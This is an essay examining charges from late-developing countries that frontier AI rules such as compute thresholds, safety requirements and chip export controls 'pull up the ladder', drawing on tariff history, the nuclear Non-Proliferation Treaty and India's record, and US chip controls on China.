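# Ladder-pulling objections to frontier AI rules from late-developing countries

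## What the ladder-pulling charge says

Ladder-pulling is when leaders deny latecomers the means they themselves used to rise, intentionally or not. Officials and scholars from late-developing countries (those that industrialised after today's rich countries) make this charge against proposals to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made it when he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." By "pacing" he meant slowing the frontier down. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had asked developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they backed the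 idea.

Dar did not reject pacing, and *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) describes his position as a middle one. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he feared that a few would set the speed while restrictions held everyone else back, and that a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. Most of the countries that share this fear belong to the Global South, the loose political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. China is a disputed case because it industrialised late but is now an AI leader. The complaint is older than AI. India has long made a similar one about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and economists were already arguing about ladder-pulling in the nineteenth century.

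### List, Chang and the tariff record

The ladder image comes from *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), by the German economist Friedrich List. List held that free competition between two nations benefits both only when they are at nearly the same level of industry. He thought a nation that had fallen behind should first build up its manufacturing under tariff protection and open its markets later. He argued that Britain had done this and then preached free trade to everyone else. Whoever reaches the summit, he wrote, "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". List confined his advice to nations that already had the material and mental means to industrialise, a limit that later users of the image tend to drop.

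Ha-Joon Chang, a Cambridge economist, revived the image in his 2002 book *Kicking Away the Ladder*. His target was the advice that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund gave to poor countries: open your markets, privatise, protect patents. In a summary of the book that the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus published in 2003, he set that advice against what the rich countries had done when they were poor. His main exhibit is a set of average tariffs on manufactured goods, compiled by the historian Paul Bairoch. Some of the figures, as percentages of the goods' value:

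| | 1820 | 1875 | 1913 | 1925 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45–55 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 23 |
| United States | 35–45 | 40–50 | 44 | 37 | 14 |
| Germany (Prussia in 1820) | 8–12 | 4–6 | 13 | 20 | 26 |
| Japan | not meaningful | 5 | 30 | n.a. | n.a. |

Britain dropped its tariffs once its factories led the world. The United States kept some of the world's highest tariffs until the Second World War and promoted free trade afterwards, when it had no industrial rival. Germany, List's own country, gave its manufacturers fairly little protection.

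Japan is the most useful case for thinking about AI rules because the leading countries bound a latecomer instead of only preaching to it. Treaties with the Western powers capped Japan's tariffs at 5% until 1911. According to Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, the Japanese state responded by using other tools: model factories and shipbuilding subsidies.

Economic historians have mostly disputed what Chang infers from the tariff figures rather than the figures themselves. Irwin (2004), in a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, objects that high tariffs followed by growth do not show that the tariffs caused the growth. The United States also had high literacy, widespread land ownership, secure property and a huge internal market, and might have prospered in spite of its trade policy. Irwin also objects that Chang looked only at countries that succeeded, and compares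 him to a doctor who finds smokers among the long-lived but never checks how many of the short-lived smoked. Finally, he argues that nobody had removed the ladder, since world trade rules allow developing countries to protect chosen industries, and many stopped doing so because it had worked badly.

Later research partly supports each side. In *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?*, Klein and Meissner (2024) studied American industries between 1870 and 1909 and judged the era's tariffs unlikely to have made the country a competitive manufacturer. Their method, explained in NBER's *Tariffs and US Labor Productivity* (2025), relies on duties that charged a fixed sum per unit. Changes in a good's foreign price therefore changed its effective tariff rate for reasons unrelated to lobbying in Washington. Higher rates were associated with lower output per worker and with more small, unproductive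 firms. About two dozen of the newest industries may have been exceptions, though the estimates for them are imprecise.

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses the Napoleonic Wars as a natural experiment. The wars shielded some French regions from British trade more than others, and the better shielded regions built more mechanised cotton spinning and kept their lead. Juhász was cautious about applying this result to the present, telling the American Economic Association (2017) that firms now move technology and people across borders far more easily, and that infant-industry arguments work only for countries behind the technological frontier.

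So the record strongly supports Chang's claim that the leaders, while rising, did not follow the rules they later recommended. It supports his claim that protection caused their rise only in places. On this second point, critics of frontier AI rules have a stronger case than Chang, because economists still dispute whether tariffs helped countries rise at all, whereas few people doubt that computing power does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that the general performance of large models improves predictably as developers apply more computing power, so a country that loses access to it suffers a real loss.

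### Thresholds, safety requirements and compute controls

A frontier AI regime is a set of national or international rules for frontier AI. The rules that draw the ladder-pulling charge are mostly thresholds, safety requirements and chip controls. All of them depend on the concept of compute, which means the computing power used to train or run AI models and the chips that supply it.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. Under the European Union's AI Act, extra duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model reaches that amount or is expected to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A capability threshold is instead a level of dangerous ability, shown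 in tests, above which a rule applies. Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can work out the number before training begins, when there is no model to test.

The usual estimate is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is a rule of thumb for language models. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass that corrects the parameters takes about four. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is roughly 1/130 of the European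 threshold.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which part of the network is divided into many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, those that a token uses. If the 3.8 billion parameters in the example were the active part of a model ten times larger, the estimate would stay the same. A developer with few chips can therefore build a large model and stay well under a threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) also describes a hardware-based method that starts from the chips and how long they ran.

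A fixed threshold can put latecomers at a disadvantage as it becomes outdated. As *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, "Today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". If a legislature sets a threshold just below the largest models of one year, a latecomer who reaches that scale four years later faces duties written for the leaders, who by then have far more powerful models. A threshold that rises with the frontier would spare the latecomer those duties. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points to a separate weakness, which is that most frontier laws assume capability comes from ever larger initial training runs. Where it comes from elsewhere, a threshold can miss dangerous models and still burden harmless ones.

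Safety requirements such as testing before release, outside evaluation, reporting or licensing leave a latecomer free to build AI but make it more expensive. An audit that a giant company can easily afford may take a large share of a young firm's budget. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, warns that licensing regimes and heavy reporting rules that might suit Brussels or Beijing could stifle start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília.

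Compute controls, which restrict who may buy, own or use advanced AI chips, are the harshest of these tools because they can stop a project before it starts. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons they appeal to governments. Large training runs are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry data centres. Officials can count chips and measure what they do. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. And a small number of firms dominate the key steps of production. Each of these features also puts a restricted country at a disadvantage. The paper lists concentration of power among the risks and advises leaving small-scale computing alone. It also notes that governments could use the same controls to spread AI development across more countries, so who loses depends on how governments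 use them.

### The charge as an argument

Against any particular rule, the full charge runs as follows:

1. The rule binds latecomers, in law or in practice.
2. The leaders did not have to obey it while they were rising.
3. It keeps latecomers from catching up.
4. The gain in safety does not justify this.
5. The latecomers did not consent.

If all five claims hold, the rule is unjust to the latecomers. The claims about binding, escape and catching up are factual, and if they hold, the rule is ladder-pulling as defined above. Whether it is also unjust depends on the claims about safety and consent.

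The claim that the leaders developed without such rules is the easiest of these to establish. When the European AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the leading companies had already built and sold several generations of models without such a law. But a defender of the rules can concede this without weakening their case much, because the early models were less capable, and a rule that would have been pointless for them may be sensible for their successors.

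A rule whose threshold is far above anything a country's developers can afford does not affect them today, so the complaint is then about some later year. The claim about catching up has a similar problem, because the gap was wide before anyone wrote frontier rules. LaForge reports that investors put $335 billion into American AI companies between 2013 and 2023, 30 times what they put into Indian ones. Of the 109 most important machine learning models in the count he cites, 101 came from the United States, Western Europe or China. These figures suggest that a lack of money and chips would hold most countries back under any rules or none. By List's forgotten limit, a rule can only take the ladder from countries in a position to climb it, which today means a handful of larger developing countries and perhaps some regional alliances.

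The argument probably depends most on the claim about safety, which has no real counterpart in the tariff dispute. Britain told other nations that free trade would make them richer, and a nation that doubted this and kept its tariffs mostly bore the risk itself. Advocates of frontier restrictions say that a dangerous model built in one country could harm people in every country. Dar acknowledged this when he said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI. A critic who accepts this must argue that the particular rule adds little safety, or that a less exclusionary rule would add as much.

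A government that agrees to limits in return for benefit sharing, meaning access to AI, compute, skills or money for countries outside the frontier, has less reason to complain later. Its consent weakens the complaint less if the only alternative offered was to get nothing.

### Four versions and their tests

People who make the charge seldom mean all of it, and a defender who refutes one version often leaves the others untouched.

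The most hostile version of the charge is that the leaders want to keep rivals down and use safety as cover. Chang makes a similar allegation about Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs in 1846. In Foreign Policy In Focus, he quotes the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden, who thought that American and German factories would probably never have arisen if British workers' food had been cheaper. For AI, comparable evidence would be internal papers, candid remarks by officials, or a rule that restricts rivals but exempts allies whose models are just as dangerous. The allegation would be weaker if the leaders accepted the same limit to their own real disadvantage, or chose the less exclusionary of two equally safe designs. A leading company's profit from a rule is weak evidence of bad intent, since people can sincerely want rules that benefit them.

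The charge can also be that a rule keeps today's ranking of countries in place, whatever its makers intended. Testing this claim means measuring the distance between a latecomer's best models and the frontier, or its share of the world's compute, before and after the rule, and comparing the change with that in similar countries the rule spared. The claim gains support if the bound countries fall further behind while the others hold their position. It loses support if the distance shrinks as fast as it did before, or if a comparable gap opens in countries the rule never touched. Juhász could study a war that assigned protection more or less by accident. AI offers only a few countries and a few years to compare, so verdicts on this version will usually be tentative. Even a latecomer that catches up under a rule might have caught up sooner without it.

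Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix record. Her argument was about voice. A country that must follow rules it had little part in writing is a rule-taker, even if the rules are good and its industry thrives. The tests concern procedure: who drafted the text, who could vote or veto, and whether any latecomer's objection changed a clause. Showing only that latecomers attended should not count as refuting the charge.

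The general evidence for this version of the charge is fairly strong. LaForge cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, in which two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China and 7% from Latin America and Africa. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, likewise find that Western states and companies dominate the field and often sideline other countries' priorities. But a count of policies measures how much each region has written, not whether anyone shut the others out. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, finds that the rules for advanced AI are taking shape without substantial African input, and warns of "governance dependency". It also argues that governments that put off engaging with long-term AI risks may be narrowing their own options, which suggests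 that their limited role may be partly the result of their own choices.

The last version of the charge concerns lasting dependence. A country may have plenty of AI but rent all of it, on terms that a foreign company or government can change. To confirm this version, a critic would have to show that the country has few suppliers and would find it hard to switch, that someone has cut off customers or plausibly could, and that the rule increased the country's dependence. Secure contracts with several competing suppliers would be evidence against it, as would good open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

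The remedy is also in dispute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers advanced economies outside the two jurisdictions that develop frontier models. It reports the analyst Leicht's argument that pursuing AI sovereignty is what leaves such states on a "permanent periphery". If that is right, a country could become dependent by refusing the leading jurisdictions' systems as well as by buying them, and a critic of frontier rules would have to show which had happened.

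## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and India's charge of nuclear apartheid

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested in October 1964. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, when it was too late for any other country to qualify. India did not test until 1974, so it could join only as a country without nuclear weapons, and it has never signed.

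### What each class of country owes

| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Must not pass them on or help others to make them | Must not make them, receive them or seek help with them |
| Inspection | None required | Inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Deadlines | No date for disarmament | Inspection agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks |
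| Changing the treaty | Each has a veto | Only members of the inspectorate's governing board have a veto |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections. Article III also forbids every member to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA can inspect the material involved. Members would have to amend the treaty to admit India as a nuclear-weapon state, and any of the five states that already have that status could block the amendment.

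In return, the other members received two promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, with particular regard for developing areas. Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Read literally, it requires only negotiation and sets no deadline. Many countries without nuclear weapons thought the treaty was a poor exchange. Argentina's diplomats called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

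The treaty was provisional for its first 25 years, which gave these countries some leverage. Article X called for a conference after 25 years to choose, by majority, between extending the treaty indefinitely and renewing it for fixed periods. With fixed periods, they could have asked what the five had done about disarmament before agreeing to another term. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. The countries without weapons had enough votes to choose otherwise, so the five did not simply force the extension on them, although a great power can put heavy pressure on a small country's vote.

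### From the Geneva talks to the 1974 test

India helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s as a member of the disarmament committee in Geneva, but refused to sign it. Its delegates wanted the treaty to ban the nuclear powers, as well as everyone else, from making nuclear weapons. They also objected to the ban on "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers of the time hoped to use for mining and digging canals. In 1967 V. C. Trivedi, India's ambassador to the talks, told the committee that countries with civil nuclear programmes could tolerate apartheid in weapons, but not in the use of nuclear technology for economic development.

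India also had a security problem. It had fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India sought outside guarantees against China and found none. The Chinese test also surprised Washington and Moscow, and *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an assessment from the American think tank CSIS, credits it with bringing the two superpowers together to create the treaty. The leading nuclear powers thus agreed to keep other countries from getting the bomb just after a poor country had acquired it.

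India abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968. The roll call that the IAEA printed with the treaty's text lists 21 abstentions, 18 from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and four votes against, from Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia. France, one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, also abstained. Most developing countries voted in favour, so India did not speak for latecomers as a whole.

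On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had signed no treaty that forbade the test, but suppliers now had good reason to worry about civil nuclear sales, since one had led to a bomb.

Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They published common export rules in 1978. In 1992 they extended the rules to dual-use goods, which have both civil and weapons uses, and agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT were exempt, but India would have had to give up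 its weapons option to comply. The group makes its rules by consensus, without a treaty, and they restricted what India could buy even though it had not signed the NPT.

### Singh's argument

India tested three devices on 11 May 1998, three years to the day after the treaty's indefinite extension, and two more on 13 May. Pakistan followed with tests on 28 and 30 May. That autumn Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*.

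Singh argues that because all nations' security interests are equal and legitimate, either every country should disarm or every country should have an equal claim to security. India had first sought disarmament. It called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965, a ban on the use of nuclear weapons in 1978, a freeze in 1982 and the phased elimination of all such weapons in 1988. The nuclear powers rejected most of these proposals.

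Singh argues that the nuclear powers kept their own weapons, which showed they thought deterrence worked. If it works in the West, he asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He adds that the five powers use nuclear weapons as a currency of power, and asks why India alone should devalue its own.

Singh then explains why India acted in 1998, when it had been able to build a bomb for 24 years but had held back. He thinks the 1995 extension made the five arsenals permanently legitimate. A year later, the five offered the world the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, after conducting more than 2,000 tests of their own. The treaty could enter into force only if 44 listed countries agreed to it, including India, which had already refused. Singh calls this clause coercive and says China had insisted on it. India feared that it would gradually lose the option of building weapons if it waited.

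In Singh's account, the threat from India's neighbours was also growing. China was passing nuclear and missile technology to Pakistan in breach of the NPT, without being punished. Most other countries without a bomb could rely on an ally that had one, as Japan and South Korea did. Only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. Singh calls this arrangement "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", so his complaint is partly about who has protection, as well as who has the bomb.

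He concludes that India had broken no obligation, because it had signed neither treaty, and that it was now a nuclear-weapon state whether or not anyone recognised it. He offers a moratorium on further tests, agreements not to use nuclear weapons first, and talks on ending the production of bomb material.

The test ban fits the ladder image best. The five nuclear-weapon states tested for as long as they needed to, then proposed that everyone stop. By 1996 the United States was replacing test explosions with simulations on supercomputers, whose export to India it restricted.

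Singh's appeal to equality is hard to answer, but any country with a nuclear-armed rival could make the same case, starting with Pakistan. If they all acted on it, there would be many more nuclear states. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal rejected Singh's case on its facts, arguing that India was safer in early 1998 than it had been ten years before because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. The critic also pointed out that India itself had long called nuclear deterrence abhorrent. Singh partly concedes this when he writes that India had moved from being totally moralistic to a little more realistic.

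Singh insists that India's motive for the tests was security. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* gives equal weight to a "widespread public thirst for international recognition". In a book chapter on the Brookings website (2016), Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who negotiated with Singh after the tests, traced them to long-standing differences over the rules.

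As a complaint about weapons, though, the charge fits the definition of ladder-pulling poorly, because the leading countries probably did not rise by means of the bomb. The UN Charter, which named the five permanent members of the Security Council, was signed in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. Germany and Japan grew rich without nuclear weapons. Trivedi's worry about economic development is closer to the ladder that List and Chang had in mind, and it can be tested against what happened when India tried to buy technology.

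### The Cray, the PARAM and the 2008 waiver

The United States imposed separate export controls on supercomputers because they can help design warheads and missiles. In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray, the leading American make. Washington refused the more powerful model that India wanted, but in 1987 it cleared a smaller one for weather forecasting, with conditions on its use, though Indians usually remember the outcome as a flat refusal.

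In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune to build a supercomputer in India. Its engineers completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. They had no processor to rival Cray's, so they wired together many cheap ones and split each calculation among them. The largest version had a theoretical peak speed of about a billion operations a second, higher than that of the Cray India had failed to get. Many programs ran far below that peak because some calculations are hard to split.

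The American denial did spur India to build PARAM, and Indian officials have been proud of the machine ever since. But its processors were transputers made by the British company Inmos. The United States had withheld a finished machine while other countries sold good components, which Indian engineers used to build their own. Controls on the components by every country that makes them would have left India far fewer ways around the denial. Washington also had to raise the permitted speed several times in the 1990s because ordinary computers kept overtaking it.

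Nuclear power suffered more. Canada withdrew after the 1974 test, leaving a reactor in Rajasthan that Indian engineers finished years late. They went on to develop their own line of reactors, but in 2000 India had less than 3,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, far short of the 10,000 planned. India also has little high-grade uranium ore, and by 2008 a fuel shortage had forced many of its reactors to run at about half capacity.

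In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under strong American pressure, exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India kept its weapons, but agreed in return to separate its civil and military programmes, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Imported uranium ended the shortage at the inspected reactors, which is fairly direct evidence that the denial of imports had been holding them back. It was not the only obstacle, however. American companies hoped to sell India new reactors but built none for well over a decade after the exemption, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims for accident damage.

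Denying India nuclear technology evidently did not stop it from developing weapons. Denial may have slowed the programme, but Singh attributes the 24 years between tests to restraint, and there is no way to know what India would have done under open trade.

The waiver strengthens the suspicion that the line between haves and have-nots was never only about safety. India had still not joined the NPT in 2008, and it had tested five more devices since 1974, but Washington now wanted it as a partner. Pakistan has received no similar waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Defenders of the deal can correctly reply that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. Yet India still does not belong to the group. An issue brief from IPCS (2025), a think tank in New Delhi, lists the group among the institutions that have failed to answer Indian and Pakistani calls for membership.

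### Whether the treaty stopped the bomb from spreading

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens have the money and skill to build a bomb. No country has built one while under the treaty's inspections. North Korea, the only member to withdraw, did so three years before its first nuclear test.

Sceptics reply that the treaty reflects restraint rather than causing it. They argue that most signatories never wanted a bomb, and that the few countries that did stayed out or cheated. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

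The best attempt to answer the sceptics' point is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

This method is weakened by governments hiding their interest in the bomb, so two countries can look alike in the data but want different things. But CSIS explains that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Records of secret programmes are also poor, and there are so few cases that recoding one or two can change a result.

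Individual cases suggest that inspection helped, though not reliably. In 1991 coalition forces found that Iraq, a treaty member under inspection, had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 or so that the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. The agency responded by looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones, and 133 countries have since accepted a stricter inspection agreement. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. It did better in Iran, where it exposed much of a secret programme in reports from 2003 onwards. CSIS concludes that the treaty probably made it harder for countries to build a bomb and easier to stop those that tried, and this seems right.

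If only countries with no interest in nuclear weapons had obeyed the treaty, it would have protected nobody and deprived nobody of much. Evidence that the treaty worked therefore strengthens both the complaint that it restricted countries and the justification for restricting them. Critics of AI rules face a similar difficulty, because arguing that a rule is useless tends to weaken the argument that it does harm.

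### Whether the five kept their promises

A 2005 IAEA Bulletin article on the treaty describes peaceful technology as a system of rewards for giving up weapons. Much of the reward comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supplies training, equipment and expert advice for medicine and farming as well as power. In 2009 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the programme's effect was limited by shortages of money, outdated measures of success and doubts about whether projects would last. The programme did help, but it provided far less than the treaty's "fullest possible exchange".

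Developing countries have also complained that politics decides who gets help. Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela were among those that accused the IAEA's board of using the programme as a political tool when it cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats answered that the board could not support projects that might lead to a bomb. GAO's findings are evidence against a general pattern of denying help. Its auditors worried that neither the United States nor the IAEA systematically limited the help given to countries that might pose a proliferation or terrorism risk.

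Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is to share civil nuclear technology. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries that received IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a civil programme gives a country more of the skills it needs for a bomb, but argues that it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect. The two findings are compatible, since fuel-cycle work such as enrichment is much closer to bomb-making than running a power station. Together they favour withholding a few sensitive technologies and sharing the rest freely, which is a narrower restriction than the one India faced after 1992.

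The disarmament promise has fared worse. Uppsala University (2026) reports that reductions in the world's nuclear stockpile have stalled over the last decade and that all the nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, has expired.

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. Their May 2026 conference in New York ended without an agreed document, as had those of 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. Many other delegations wanted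 the text to address the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

The drafting matters more to the apartheid charge than the deadlock does. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. The final version called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. The earliest draft had included the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons, but that line was also removed, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Singh's 1998 warning that the extension would make the five arsenals permanent looks largely right.

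Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear-weapon states after the conference that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain regardless. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* describes the same danger in legal terms, saying that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, although each side accepted its own in exchange for the other's. A latecomer might conclude that it should get its benefits, or at least dates for them, before it signs away anything it cannot easily take back.

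### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the differences between the two technologies can be instructive too, because many of these works use nuclear history as a warning or a source of concepts rather than as a template. This is a reply to critics, who often say the technologies are too different to compare.

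AI rules could easily draw a line by date, as the NPT did. A freeze on training runs larger than today's would let the leaders keep the models they had already trained, and for everyone else it would act much like the treaty's 1967 cut-off. The European compute threshold is different because it applies to any developer who reaches it. Several AI proposals borrow openly from the NPT, including one called NPT+ that would allow a limited spread of advanced AI alongside benefit sharing. Hatz notes that plans built on a "club" of advanced states risk deepening global inequality. People have made the same criticism of the nuclear order.

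The supplier cartel is the part of the nuclear regime that applies most directly to AI. Sastry and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. India's experience suggests that a country can stay out of a treaty and still be subject to the suppliers' rules, and that the suppliers may later make an exception for a friendly country.

Hatz also summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues about timing. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States offered to hand atomic energy over to an international authority. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the bomb, refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers see a shared benefit in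 restraint. The precedent is discouraging for latecomers because the superpowers settled their differences partly by agreeing to restrict other countries.

The comparison does not hold for ownership, because governments built the first bombs, whereas private companies build frontier AI. A government that promised to share AI under a new Article IV would have to buy it from a company or compel the company to hand it over.

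The greatest difference, and the most helpful to critics of AI rules, is that AI has uses throughout the economy. The NPT's drafters could offer countries electricity and medical isotopes in exchange for forgoing the bomb because civilian and military uses were mostly separate, although India's "peaceful" explosion showed that they overlapped. An AI model with dangerous capabilities may also write software or help design drugs, so a country that gave up frontier models would lose much more than a weapon. Trivedi said that his country could live with apartheid in weapons but not in development, and a limit on frontier AI might impose both.

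Software is also easy to copy. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, no supplier can take it back, and Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to this. This weakens the lock-in charge as long as such models are good, but also the case for the rule, since anyone can copy a dangerous model too.

Finally, AI has no agreed equivalent of the bomb. It is clear which countries had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and after Hiroshima nobody doubted what such a device could do. The works that Hatz reviews repeatedly mention the lack of any similar consensus on AI's risks. Singh disputed who could have nuclear weapons without ever disputing that they were dangerous, but a government that objects to frontier AI rules can dispute the danger as well.

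## US chip controls on China and whether they froze the frontier

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, a close parallel to the nuclear suppliers' cartel. China has money, engineers and a chip industry that India lacked in 1974, and it is the only late-developing country with AI companies near the frontier. Its record since 2022 is therefore the best available test of whether compute controls keep today's ranking of countries from changing.

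American officials have been fairly open about wanting to stay ahead. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Even the January 2026 rule that relaxed the controls refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" (Federal Register, 2026). The most hostile version of the ladder-pulling charge relies on remarks like these. But Washington's stated reason for wanting the lead is national security, above all China's military use of AI, and an official can sincerely hold that view.

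### What the United States restricts

The October 2022 rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

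Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, an A100 with slower links to other chips. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links, so that processing performance alone could bring a chip under the rule. It also added a limit on performance per square millimetre to catch smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a processing performance score of only 2,368 but has fast memory, so it runs finished models much better than it trains new ones. The US government has since reversed its policy on the H20 twice.

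| Date | Change | Best Nvidia chip China could lawfully buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on chips and chipmaking machines | A800, later the H800 |
| October 2023 | Processing performance alone can trigger the limits | H20 |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and more machines | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
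| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for stronger chips | H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on chips abroad that serve Chinese companies | H200, though Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

The controls on chipmaking machines get less attention but may matter more. The 2022 rule restricted equipment for making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and for making advanced memory. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that American ones do not, added their own controls in 2023. The Dutch had already withheld the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines that expose each wafer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. The Dutch and Japanese rules still do not fully match the American ones, and one bill in the US Senate would compel both countries to match American restrictions on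 exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

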